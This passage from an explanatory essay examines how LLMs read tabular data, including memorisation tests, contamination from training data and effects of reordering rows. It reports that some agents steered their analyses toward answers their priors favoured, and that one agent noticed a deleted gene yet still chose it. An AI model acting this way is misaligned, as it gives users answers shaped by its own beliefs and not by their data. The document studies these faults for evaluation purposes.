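However, these numbers favour the model. The 92% is Opus 4.5's score on several kinds of neutral plot, and the model probably mistakes a clear rising line for a falling one much less often than it makes other mistakes. If that happened less than about once in 1,000 times, the model should trust its reading of the plot. People also edit files before analysing them, so data that contradict expectations may be more common than one in 1,000. And a model that can run code can calculate the correlation instead of relying on the plot.

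Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, studied how priors affect whole analyses. He gave four AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, identical made-up data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer, with the exposure labelled as COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol. Yang had separately asked the agents which of these claims they found more likely. The study also included similar tasks about election fraud and military forecasts, with 1,800 runs in total. In all three areas, the agents said "yes" most often when the label fitted their prior and least often when it went against it.

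Yang accepts that this can be rational. But an analyst who follows Bayes' rule should analyse the data the same way whatever answer they favour, then combine the result with the prior. Some agents instead ran more analyses or chose different statistical models depending on the label. Yang calls the evidence for this suggestive, and it was clearest in the medical task.

His main reply is that people often give an agent a dataset because they want to know what that dataset shows. They may not know what the agent already believes, and they can't tell from the answer how much of it came from that belief.

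It can also lead users to count the same belief twice. Suppose a user thinks a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, and the data turn out to be uninformative. An agent with the same prior would also report odds of 4 to 1. If the user treats those odds as evidence from the data alone and multiplies them by their own, they end up at 16 to 1 without having learned anything.

A model's expectations can also come from the prompt. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents identical simulated samples and asked whether a signal could predict financial returns. Opus said "yes" in 32% of runs when told in one sentence of the prompt that this was very unlikely to work, and in 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. Some shift would be reasonable because the signals were weak or absent, but the encouraging sentence also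 led to more positive conclusions on samples with no signal. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

### Scoring a report of the conflict

A good analyst can keep a strong prior and still report what the file shows. For the reversed mtcars table, the analyst might write that fuel economy rises with horsepower in this file, that real cars show the opposite, and that the horsepower column needs checking. A scoring system should give this answer full credit, whichever explanation for the conflict the analyst thinks is more likely. It can score the description of the file separately from the mention of a conflict, as in these responses to the swapped bicycle table.

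| Response | Correct about the file | Mentions the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "Rentals peak at the commuting hours." | No | No |
| "Rentals peak at hours 6 and 22." | Yes | No |
| "Some counts look wrong, but rentals peak at the commuting hours." | No | Yes |
| "Rentals peak at hours 6 and 22, which is unusual for a city." | Yes | Yes |
| "The file has peaks at hours 6 and 22, but I suspect that someone swapped the counts and the real peaks are at 8 and 17." | Yes | Yes |

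For a test of reading, the first mark matters most. The second shows whether a user would learn that something may be wrong.

Zhang and Li use "noticing without acting" to describe an agent that sees a change in the data but keeps its original answer. In one test, they asked an agent to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, after deleting that gene from the file. The agent pointed out that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark gave it full marks because the answer key still listed the deleted gene.

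Under their own measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, an agent gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original file, changes its answer or raises a warning when the evidence is gone, and gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed. On 18 questions, Claude agents had an ordinary accuracy of 95% but an evidence-grounded accuracy of 41%.

The check on reversed evidence accepts only the new answer, though. An agent would fail if it reported the reversal accurately but chose the old answer because it suspected an error in the file. A tester can avoid this by asking separately what the file shows and what is probably true.

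The test also needs unaltered files, to catch models that report a conflict whether or not the file was altered. If a model reports a conflict in 70% of runs on altered files and 60% of runs on the originals, its warnings are weak evidence that a file was altered.

Half points are easy to misread when a benchmark reports only the average. A score of 25% on TrustDABench could come from a model that declines a quarter of the questions and answers the rest without comment, or from one that answers every question but mentions the problem half the time. Users would learn of the problem more often from the second model, so testers should report how often each kind of response occurred.

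## Has the model seen this very file before?

The models that misdescribed the reversed mtcars plot may have memorized the original table. A tester can check whether a model has memorized a file by showing it one part and asking for another. If the withheld values are random and the model reproduces them exactly, they were almost certainly in its training data.

Suppose a model receives the bicycle table without the last three rental counts and correctly supplies 176, 204 and 47. Someone guessing whole numbers at random between 38 and 231 would get all three right about once in 7.3 million attempts. A failure is much less informative. If a model that had trained on the table could recite those counts one time in ten, success would multiply the odds that it had seen the table by about 730,000, while failure would lower them by only 10%.

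Bordt, Nori and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024). Memory tests have high significance, so they rarely flag a dataset the model hasn't seen. But nobody knows their power, which is the share of memorised datasets they detect.

One reason is that a model can have memorised a dataset and still not reproduce it for a particular prompt. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, gives the example of FICO, a credit risk dataset. In ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it did not know the dataset's column names, but it listed them when the prompt included examples from other datasets. A model can also have seen a dataset without memorising it, because memorisation usually takes repeated exposure.

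The missing values have to be hard to predict. Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers, has many nearly identical rows, so a model could complete some of them by luck. In one run on FICO, the only row GPT-4 completed correctly was one of many that repeat the number −9.

### Four memory tests

Bordt and colleagues devised four tests and released them as a software package called tabmemcheck. Each prompt includes solved examples from other datasets, which show the model what to do without revealing anything about the dataset under test.

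1. **Header test.** The model gets the column names and first few rows of a file, cut off in the middle of a row, and has to continue. On Adult, a table of US census records, GPT-4 returned the next seven rows exactly.
2. **Row completion.** The model gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to supply the next one. On Iris, GPT-4 got 125 of 136 rows exactly right.
3. **Feature completion.** The model gets a single row with one highly varied value removed. On Diabetes, a table of patients, the team removed a score with three decimal places, and GPT-4 restored it in 243 of 250 rows.
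4. **First token.** The prompt is the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the answer counts. (A token is the small piece of text that a model writes at each step.) On Diabetes, GPT-4 was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for the best simple prediction method.

The last test works best when the rows are in random order, because the earlier rows then contain no clue to the next one. Adult's rows are in random order, and GPT-4 got 27% of the first tokens right, about as many as it would have by always choosing the most common token.

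Someone who runs these tests on an assistant should switch off its web search and code tools, because otherwise it could download a famous file.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised

Bordt and colleagues tested six datasets that were on the internet before 2021 and five that were newer or less accessible. The newer ones were Spaceship Titanic, a 2022 dataset of invented passengers; ACS Income and ACS Travel, drawn from a 2022 US survey; and ICU, which the team compiled from data on 102 patients. The fifth, FICO, is available only to people who register. The table shows how many rows and single values the models reproduced.

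| Dataset | Opening rows recited | Random rows, GPT-3.5 | Random rows, GPT-4 | Single values, GPT-3.5 | Single values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Yes | 194/250 | 222/250 | 238/250 | 236/250 |
| Iris | Yes | 35/136 | 125/136 | No suitable column | No suitable column |
| Wine | Yes | 16/164 | 84/164 | 77/178 | 131/178 |
| Diabetes | Yes | 18/250 | 79/250 | 237/250 | 243/250 |
| Adult | Yes | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 |
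| California Housing | Yes | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 1/250 |
| FICO | No | 1/250 | 2/250 | 2/250 | 14/250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | No | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 2/250 |
| ICU | No | 0/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| ACS Income | No | 0/25 | 0/25 | 2/25 | 2/25 |
| ACS Travel | No | 0/25 | 0/25 | 2/25 | 0/25 |

Both models had memorised the opening rows of all six older datasets, which often appear in tutorials and shared notebooks. They had also memorised rows from the middle of Titanic, Iris, Wine and Diabetes. The team found no evidence that either model had memorised any of the five newer datasets. The few values the models got right there were probably guesses. In the two ACS tables, for example, the missing value was a person's occupation, which a model can sometimes predict.

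On the Diabetes dataset, GPT-3.5 completed only 18 of 250 rows but restored 237 of 250 single missing values. The rest of the row seems to have served as a cue. A tester who ran only the row test would have greatly underestimated what the model remembered.

### One dataset in four presentations

A model that can recite a dataset does not necessarily use that memory when it analyses the file. To test this, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 solved examples from a dataset and asked them to predict the outcome for other rows, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. They presented the data in four ways, each building on the one before:

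- **Original:** the values and column names are as they appear in the file, and the prompt names the dataset.
- **Perturbed:** every number except zero has at least one changed digit, which shifts it by about 1%. New values replace identifiers such as passengers' names. The prompt still names the dataset.
- **Renamed:** the columns have new names with the same meaning, so "BMI" becomes "Body mass index". Categories have new labels, numbers have two decimal places, and the prompt no longer names the dataset.
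- **Standardised:** the columns are called X1, X2 and so on, and numbers replace the categories. Every numeric column has a mean of zero and the same spread.

These are GPT-4's accuracies on three of the memorised datasets and on ACS Income, which it had shown no sign of having memorised:

| Presentation | Titanic | Diabetes | Wine | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
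| Perturbed | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Renamed | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Standardised | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The drop from 0.96 to 0.82 on Titanic mostly reflects memory of exact rows. Changing a passenger's fare by 1% hardly affects a sensible prediction, but the row no longer matches the one in memory. Some of the drop may instead come from losing real clues in the names, such as the title "Master", which marked young boys. Still, GPT-4 far outscored logistic regression, a standard statistical method that scored 0.79, on the original data and was practically level with it on the renamed data, which suggests that memory helped.

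Comparing results on the perturbed and renamed versions isolates the effect of recognizing the dataset as a whole by its title, headings and codes. The difference was two points on Titanic, which could be chance, and eight points on Wine.

The last step removes names, units and category labels so that the model can't rely on general knowledge. A model that knows what "age" and "education" mean can make a fair guess about someone's income without having seen the file, but it can't do that when the columns are called X1 and X2. GPT-4 lost 15 points on Titanic at this step and 20 on ACS Income, where this was the only substantial drop. Because names, units and labels are all removed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered most.

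Diabetes is an exception. GPT-4 could restore almost any missing score in that file, and recalling the outcomes in the same way would have given it nearly perfect accuracy. But it scored 0.74 on the original data and 0.73 on the perturbed data, so it apparently made little use of what it had memorised when making predictions. Across the five memorised datasets in this experiment, GPT-4 lost about six points on average from the original to the renamed data, and Titanic alone accounts for half of that loss.

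A positive memory test is a reason to distrust a good result on that file, but it does not prove that memory produced the result. Testing the model on a perturbed version of the file gives better evidence, because it shows whether the result depends on the exact values.

### Realistic rows without the file

California Housing has 20,640 rows describing the location, population and house prices of districts in California. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the dataset's name, its column names and examples from other datasets, then asked it for rows. The model wrote rows that it had not copied from the file, and the correlations between their columns matched those in the real data.

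Temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's word choice varies, affected how realistic the rows were. At low temperatures, the rows clustered around the most typical district. At higher temperatures, they spread out much like the real data, and at very high ones, some fell outside the range of the real values.

The earlier paper calls this "learning", meaning that a model has picked up how the values in a dataset are related. It distinguishes learning from knowing facts such as column names and permitted values, and from memorising particular rows. GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about California Housing, although it completed none of 250 random rows. In the same paper, generated Titanic passengers had an average age of 28.8, compared with 30.3 in the real file.

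A realistic summary of a well-known dataset is therefore not evidence that a model read the file. The model could write rows like these from memory, or produce their averages and correlations directly. For California Housing, the row test would not detect this.

### The tests on open models

Open-weight models gave weaker results. Bordt and colleagues ran the header and row tests on five of them, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B. Most could recite the opening rows of the popular datasets, but they could usually recite random rows only from Iris.

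Silvestri and colleagues later ran all four tests on six open models, most of them smaller. None reproduced a single row or missing value from Adult in 250 attempts, and none completed more than 12 of 250 Titanic rows. On Iris, the results varied enormously:

| Model | Iris rows completed, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 182 |
| Qwen-7B | 109 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 |
| GPT-OSS | 48 |
| Llama-8B | 5 |
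| Qwen-14B | 1 |

Silvestri and colleagues find the zeros on Adult unexpected for such a widespread dataset, but GPT-4 also failed to complete any random rows from it, although it had memorized the beginning of the file. The new finding is that the smaller models could not continue the opening rows either. Silvestri and colleagues' own multiple-choice test still found signs of exposure to Adult in the five of these models for which they list a verdict. This supports their view that verbatim recall is too coarse a measure of contamination.

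The Iris results are hard to explain by size alone, since Qwen-14B did far worse than both smaller and larger models in its family. The scoring may also be faulty, because all six models scored 0 out of 250 on the first-token test for Iris. That test is supposed to use the same prompts and answers as the row test, so a model that completed 182 rows correctly can't have gotten every first token wrong.

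### Newer models

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) used tabmemcheck to test Gemini 3.6 Flash on the Adult file. Given the column names and the first few characters of the first row, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 word for word, including the "final weight", a nearly unique number that the census assigns to each person. Elsewhere in the file, it recovered none of 25 random rows and none of 25 missing final weights. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. However, 25 attempts is a small sample, and a model that could recite 11% of the rows would still fail all 25 about one time in 20.

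Gemini also correctly filled in a missing education level in all 25 rows that Nnona tried. This isn't evidence that it memorized the file, because another column in Adult gives the same information as a number, and an ordinary statistical model can recover the level just as reliably.

Nnona then had Gemini write rows for Adult from the column names alone. In each batch of 300 rows, 208 to 211 were exact copies of the file's first 25 rows, each repeated about nine times. GPT-3.5 had produced new rows for California Housing under similar conditions, so a model asked to make up data can either invent rows or recite real ones, and both kinds of output look like the real dataset.

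Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 differently. They removed every row of one category from a dataset, showed the model the remaining rows with their categories, and asked it to classify the removed ones. An ordinary classifier always scored zero because the right answer never appeared in the examples. Opus 4.6 classified the removed rows almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and got many right on the bank and wine datasets.

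Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that such success can only come from prior knowledge of the dataset. That is probably the main explanation, but a model might also infer the answers. They were whole numbers that stood for categories, so if the examples contain only categories 0 and 1 and the new rows look unlike either, a model might answer 2 without having seen the dataset. General knowledge of flowers or tumours could also help. Running the test on an invented dataset with equally distinct categories would show how well a model can do without remembering the data.

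Some memory tests are too easy to pass. For example, *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) used tabmemcheck to test GPT-4o on a heart disease dataset. It reports that the model recovered column names such as "RestingECG" and generated realistic rows, and takes this as evidence of memorisation. The column names suggest that GPT-4o knew the dataset. But only exact copies of unpredictable values would show that it had memorised the rows, since GPT-3.5 had already produced realistic rows that weren't copies.

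### Data from after the cutoff

Another way to rule out memory is to use data from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. Bordt and colleagues showed how much memory can matter by having GPT-4 predict share prices and exchange rates from the values of the previous 20 days. Its average error on the NASDAQ share index was 0.07% for 2020, before its cutoff in 2021, and 1.30% for 2022. By then GPT-4 no longer did better than repeating the previous day's value, which would have given an error of 1.20%.

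For tables, however, the data may be older than the release date. Bordt and colleagues built their ICU dataset from patient records that had been public since 2018, so the model could have seen the values even though the table was new.

A dataset can also be new to one version of a model but not to the next. The GPT-4 version used in most of the memory tests could not give the column names of Spaceship Titanic, but a later version, with training data up to December 2023, could. The later version also produced the accuracies in the four presentations above. ACS Income comes from a 2022 survey, so its date doesn't guarantee that it was new to that version. The better evidence is that changing the digits made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

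A model may have been trained on material published after its cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the cutoff usually refers to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers can add later material in post-training, when they refine the model's behaviour. On this view, anything published before the model's release could be in its training data. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same objection to benchmarks that rely on recent questions.

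A model's post-training data can be months newer than its pre-training data. *Vibenix* (2026) gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 but a post-training cutoff of July 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data run to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic's current models have a stated cutoff of June 2026, which leaves testers only a few months of newer data.

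*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding tools, has one of the more careful procedures. Before the first run, its team recorded every model's stated cutoff, the latest of which was 31 January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8. They added a 30-day buffer and used only contest problems from after 2 March. Before each batch of runs, a program also checked which model was answering, because a similarly named Gemini model had a later cutoff that would have invalidated the control. This procedure would not work for Copilot's automatic mode, which does not make clear which model answered.

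Comparing a model's scores on older and newer data can also mislead, because the newer data may be harder or easier. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74.4% of the earlier cases and 72.8% of the later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to +8.5 percentage points. The two groups also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the similar scores neither establish contamination nor rule it out.

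*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) relies on a single dataset from 2026, california_price, and notes that models did not do systematically better on it than on seven others. But if the models had memorised the others, they would have done worse on california_price, so one would expect this result whether or not they had.

Restricting access to a file may protect it from being memorised better than a recent release date does. The owner of the FICO dataset requires people to sign an agreement before downloading it, which may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 knew its column names but showed no sign of having memorised its rows.

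## What do shuffled values and renamed columns reveal?

Silvestri and colleagues, whose multiple-choice test found signs of exposure to the Adult dataset, repeat each question on three altered copies of a dataset to find out what kind of information the model uses.

### Four versions of one table

The table below adds a sky column to the bicycle table and shows the original ("real") version alongside the three altered ones. Each cell lists the hour, temperature, sky and rentals.

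| Real | Like | Obfuscated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 11, cloudy, 38 | 17, 13, clear, 47 | 6, 11, c1, 38 | 22, 22, rain, 231 |
| 8, 13, clear, 231 | 6, 21, rain, 204 | 8, 13, c0, 231 | 20, 20, cloudy, 38 |
| 11, 18, clear, 140 | 22, 13, clear, 231 | 11, 18, c0, 140 | 17, 15, cloudy, 129 |
| 14, 22, clear, 176 | 8, 11, cloudy, 38 | 14, 22, c0, 176 | 14, 11, cloudy, 93 |
| 17, 21, cloudy, 204 | 17, 22, clear, 140 | 17, 21, c1, 204 | 11, 12, rain, 65 |
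| 22, 14, rain, 47 | 11, 18, clear, 204 | 22, 14, c2, 47 | 6, 19, clear, 222 |

The "like" version draws every value at random from its own column. Some values repeat and others disappear. For example, hour 17 occurs twice here and hour 14 is gone. The obfuscated version keeps the numbers but replaces categories with codes and headings with f1, f2 and so on, and the dataset's name is removed from the prompt. The swapped version exchanges categories, so "clear" becomes "cloudy", and mirrors each number within its column's range.

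| Version | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Like | Names, labels, and roughly how each column's values are spread | Links between columns |
| Obfuscated | Numbers and links between columns | Column names, category labels, the dataset's name |
| Swapped | Names, ranges, and links between columns in altered form | Exact rows, and the usual meaning of each category |

If a column runs from N_min to N_max, the mirrored value of x is

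N_min + N_max − x

so 231 rentals become 38. The main text of the paper instead gives N_max − x − N_min, which would turn 231 rentals into −38. That formula stays within the column's range only when the minimum is 0. An appendix has the correct formula, so this is probably a misprint. The paper also states that no value maps to itself, but a value exactly halfway between the minimum and maximum does, like hour 14 in the bicycle table.

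A model could still guess some patterns in the mirrored data. Temperature and rentals both flip, so the correlation between them stays the same, and a model that expects people to cycle more in warm weather would still be right. But the commuting peaks disappear, because the busiest hours are now 22 and 6.

### Completion and existence questions

In a completion question, the model sees one row with about 20% of its columns hidden and chooses among five sets of values for the hidden columns. In an existence question, it sees five complete rows and has to pick the one that is in the dataset. The other four are copies with some values replaced. Each version of each dataset has 200 questions of each kind, covering the same row positions and columns.

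The model receives only the row or rows in the question, not the whole file, so this is a memory test. A model with no knowledge of the data should score about 20%. To make ordinary guesses less useful, the team favours rows with unusual combinations of values. They also never hide the dataset's usual prediction target, such as income in Adult, because the question would then test prediction rather than memory.

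### Three baselines and a paired test

The team compares each model with three simple programs. The random baseline picks any of the five options. The other two know how often each value occurs in each column but nothing about how columns go together. They give an option o the score

S(o) = Σ log p(v | c)

where p(v | c) is the frequency of value v in column c, and the sum covers the hidden columns. The deterministic baseline always picks the option with the highest score. The stochastic baseline picks at random, with probabilities proportional to e^S(o), so it usually favours common values too.

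McNemar's test then compares the model with a baseline, question by question. Suppose a model gets 64 of 200 questions right and the random baseline gets 40:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 13 | 51 |
| Model wrong | 27 | 109 |

The test uses only the 78 questions on which exactly one of them was right. If they were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that was right on any of these questions. The probability that the model would be right on at least 51 of the 78 would then be about 0.005. This is below the team's threshold of 0.01, so they would judge the model contaminated.

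Suppose the deterministic baseline gets 56 questions right, including 26 that the model gets wrong, and the model gets 34 right that the baseline gets wrong. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.18. The model's 64 correct answers are then good evidence that it wasn't guessing at random, but weak evidence that it used information beyond the column frequencies.

Pairing the answers helps with the two informed baselines because both sides answer the same easy and hard questions. It makes less sense with random guesses, because their accuracy doesn't depend on difficulty and a single run can be lucky. Comparing the 64 correct answers directly with the 20% expected from guessing would give a p-value below 0.0001.

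### What the six models scored

The table shows completion scores on the real version of each dataset.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-32B | Llama-70B | Judged contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 44% | 48% | 48% | 65% | 71% | 72% | All six |
| Titanic | 32% | 47% | 43% | 54% | 50% | 57% | All six |
| Credit | 20% | 52% | 35% | 69% | 81% | 39% | All but Mistral-7B |
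| Iris | 15% | 40% | 35% | 47% | 47% | 53% | The Qwen models and Llama-70B |
| Blood | 27% | 21% | 17% | 24% | 25% | 27% | None |
| Diabetes | 21% | 17% | 17% | 21% | 23% | 18% | None |
| Gamma | 21% | 13% | 17% | 20% | 14% | 20% | None |
| Mushroom | 15% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 15% | None |
| Synthetic | 15% | 17% | 15% | 14% | 10% | 18% | None |

The team therefore found contamination in four of the eight public datasets, and in 21 of the 48 public dataset-model pairs. Existence questions were harder. On Titanic, for example, Llama-70B scored 42% on them and Llama-8B scored 20%.

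The verdict for Llama-8B on Iris looks odd. The model scored 35% and was not judged contaminated, although random guessing on 200 questions would reach 35% less than once in a million attempts. The random baseline may have scored unusually high by chance, which would explain the verdict.

The synthetic dataset is a negative reference, meaning the test should find no contamination in it. A program generated its 50,000 rows across ten numeric and five categorical columns, so no model could have seen them in training. The test correctly found no contamination.

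But Qwen-32B scores 10% on it, well below the expected 20%, and luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The preference for unusual rows could explain it. If the right answer tends to be an unusual value, a model that picks the most typical one will do worse than chance.

### Does beating chance show contamination?

The team counts a model as contaminated if it significantly outperforms the random baseline on the real version. They deliberately chose this low threshold to indicate that the model has usable information about the dataset, and they treat beating the informed baselines as stronger evidence. However, a model can outperform random guessing with general knowledge alone.

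For example, one of the team's sample questions from Adult describes a man with a professional-school degree who works 67 hours a week, and hides his age, occupation and capital loss. Three of the five options put him in farming or fishing, one in clerical work and one in a professional specialty. Someone who had never heard of the dataset would probably choose the professional specialty.

The altered versions help to check how much of a model's score comes from knowing actual rows. These are Llama-70B's completion scores:

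| Dataset | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72% | 57% | 23% | 19% |
| Titanic | 57% | 54% | 12% | 28% |
| Iris | 53% | 25% | 12% | 17% |
| Credit | 39% | 23% | 32% | 68% |
| Diabetes | 18% | 18% | 14% | 42% |

On Titanic, the model did almost as well on the like version, whose rows are random combinations that it can't have memorised. It could do this by choosing common values, because right answers appear as often as they do in the column, while wrong answers are drawn from a list of the column's distinct values, where rare values are as likely to be picked as common ones. Qwen-7B picked the "existing" row more often in the like version of Adult (46%) than in the real one (30%). This comparison isn't quite even, because the real questions favour unusual rows and the like version has more typical rows in the same positions.

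The informed baselines give a stricter test. Of the 21 pairings judged contaminated, only nine also significantly outperformed at least one informed baseline on completion. Four of these were on Titanic, four were on Iris, and one was Qwen-32B on Credit. No model did so on Adult, not even Llama-70B, which scored 72%.

Beating an informed baseline isn't conclusive either. Llama-70B and Qwen-14B also beat an informed baseline on the like version of Titanic, which has no real rows to remember. Qwen-7B beat one on the swapped version of Blood with a score of 20%, which is no better than guessing. These baselines still use the original frequencies on swapped data, so they can do worse than chance.

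Iris is the most convincing case. Four models beat both random guessing and an informed baseline on the real version, but none beat an informed baseline on the like version. Qwen-32B and Qwen-7B had also completed many Iris rows in the team's rerun of the older memory tests. Some of the score may still come from knowing roughly how large these flowers are. In a sample question about the species setosa, only two of the five sepal lengths are plausible, so a model that knows the species could get half of such questions right by guessing between those two.

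The drops on the swapped and obfuscated versions are harder to interpret, because they would occur whether the model had memorised the rows or relied on the ordinary meaning of the values. For example, a model can infer that a "Husband" in Adult is male, but not once a code or another category has replaced the label. Bordt and colleagues separated these explanations better by changing the digits slightly and leaving the names alone.

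The synthetic dataset doesn't show whether the rule flags general knowledge, because general knowledge doesn't help a model with columns that have no real-world meaning. An invented census with realistic ages, degrees and occupations would be a more demanding negative reference. If models beat chance on it, the rule would be flagging general knowledge.

On Credit and Diabetes, however, Llama-70B did far better once the names were gone, and Qwen-7B and Llama-8B also improved. The models can't have got these scores by recognising a name. In Credit, they may have used links between the numbers, because the file records clients' bills and payments over several months and one month is a good guide to the next. Another of the team's results fits this explanation. When they hid half of the columns in the real version instead of 20%, Qwen-32B's score fell from 81% to 28% on Credit but rose from 71%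 to 79% on Adult. It is unclear why the names would lower scores, particularly on Diabetes.

None of this shows that the four datasets are uncontaminated. Three are so famous that exposure is likely, and the team acknowledges that its test can't rule out contamination. But a user can't tell from better-than-random guesses alone whether the model knows the file or the subject.

### Reordering rows and columns

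Unlike the changes so far, reordering whole rows or columns should not change the correct answers, but Xing, He and colleagues (2025) report in *MMTU* that it can lower models' performance. They tested models on 28,136 questions covering 25 tasks that data professionals perform, such as cleaning data, joining tables and writing database queries. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.9%. They also report that the leading models had become less sensitive to a table's format, such as CSV or JSON.

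A smaller study, *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025), found less of a problem when shuffling the columns of fairly small tables, and describes the effect as small in most cases.

| Task | Llama 3.1, original | Llama 3.1, shuffled | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 50% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| Add values | 41% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
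| Average values | 36% | 28% | 36% | 32% |

A drop from 41% to 30% is not that small, although duplicate rows lowered the same model's score more, to 20%. The lookup results may also be understated. The paper's appendix gives original scores of 76% for Llama and 66% for Qwen on lookups in tables of this size. If those are the right figures for comparison, shuffling the columns lowered both models' scores by about 30 points.

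Dong and colleagues looked for the most harmful order instead of a typical one. They search for the row order P_r and column order P_c that make the right answer A least likely, which means maximising

−log p(A | P_r T P_c, Q)

for a table T and question Q. There are too many orders to try them all. The program therefore starts with "soft" orders, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of several rows or columns, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer less likely. A penalty on mixtures pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and a final step converts the result into a real order. With 20 adjustments, this takes about ten seconds per question.

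The search needs access to a model's internals, so the team tried only simpler methods on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, such as keeping the most harmful of 20 random shuffles. The results below are for WTQ, a set of questions about tables. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one.

| Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Targeted search |
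|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | Not tested |

One random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.96 to 0.68 on the financial tables of TATQA, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 on another set, FeTaQA. Changing the column order usually lowered scores more than changing the row order. A model receives the table line by line, so moving a column changes every line, while moving a row changes only their order.

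Some of these drops may happen because shuffling the rows changes what the table means, not because the model misreads it. The team removed questions that depend on position by searching for words such as "first", "last" and "top" and then checking by hand, but this could miss a question about which event came next. In financial tables, a subheading such as "Current assets" can apply to all the rows beneath it, and shuffling breaks that connection.

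The "worst of 20" scores need another control, because a model can make occasional mistakes with the rows in any order. If it gave the right answer 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 20 attempts right only 67% of the time. Running the original table 20 times and keeping the worst answer would show how much of the drop comes from the order.

A model can be sensitive to order and still use the data. A model that ignored the table would give the same range of answers in every order, so it would pass this test. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the data badly. Asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance, it correctly answered the State of Origin series, with 62,202. After the targeted reordering, it copied out the table with errors and turned 62,202 into "62.202". It still found the right cell, but it concluded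 that the maximum was 62 and didn't name the competition.

Code may reduce the problem, because a program can select a column by name wherever it is. That may be why reordering did little harm in TrustDABench.

Reordering also provides a baseline for the other controls. Suppose a model names the wrong busiest hour in 3 of 20 runs on reordered bicycle tables. Some of its answers will then also change when the tester scrambles the rentals, even if it isn't following the new values. The scrambled tables are informative only if the answers change more often than under reordering, and change to the new correct hour.

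### Are column names a shortcut or part of the data?

Researchers disagree about whether a fair test should hide the column names. Silvestri and colleagues treat the names as surface cues that a model can use instead of knowing the rows, so they remove them in their obfuscated version. In a test of reading, hiding the names also removes the hint about commuters.

Others treat the names as part of what the table means. In *Beyond Row-Level Prediction*, Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep them in their benchmark, because people who search or organise collections of tables usually have the names too. So does someone who uploads a spreadsheet to a chat assistant. Without the headings, nobody could be sure that 231 is a number of rentals, and a model that fails on a column called f3 might do well on the user's own file, which has the original names.

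Younes and colleagues also measured how much column names matter to programs that turn a table into an embedding, so their results don't apply directly to chat models. They cut overlapping pieces from the same table and checked whether pieces that shared more cells got more similar embeddings. One program, HashingSchema, uses only column names and data types. On generated tables, its rank correlation between overlap and similarity was 0.59, and replacing the names with neutral ones lowered it by 0.29. Another, HashingText, uses the whole text of the table, including the values. Its correlation was 0.54 and changed by at most 0.05.

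So two methods can get similar scores on the original tables even when one depends heavily on column names and the other hardly at all. But HashingText only registers which pieces of text occur in a table, without understanding the values. A simple classifier using its embeddings identified what kind of generated table a part came from with 99% accuracy when other parts of the same table were in the training data, and 63% when they were not. If a method still works after the columns are renamed, it is using something else in the table, but that may only be matching text.

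Names can also interfere with a model's reading of the data, as Zhang and Li found with gene names. The higher scores on the obfuscated Credit and Diabetes data could have a similar cause, although that version also removed the category labels and the dataset's name.

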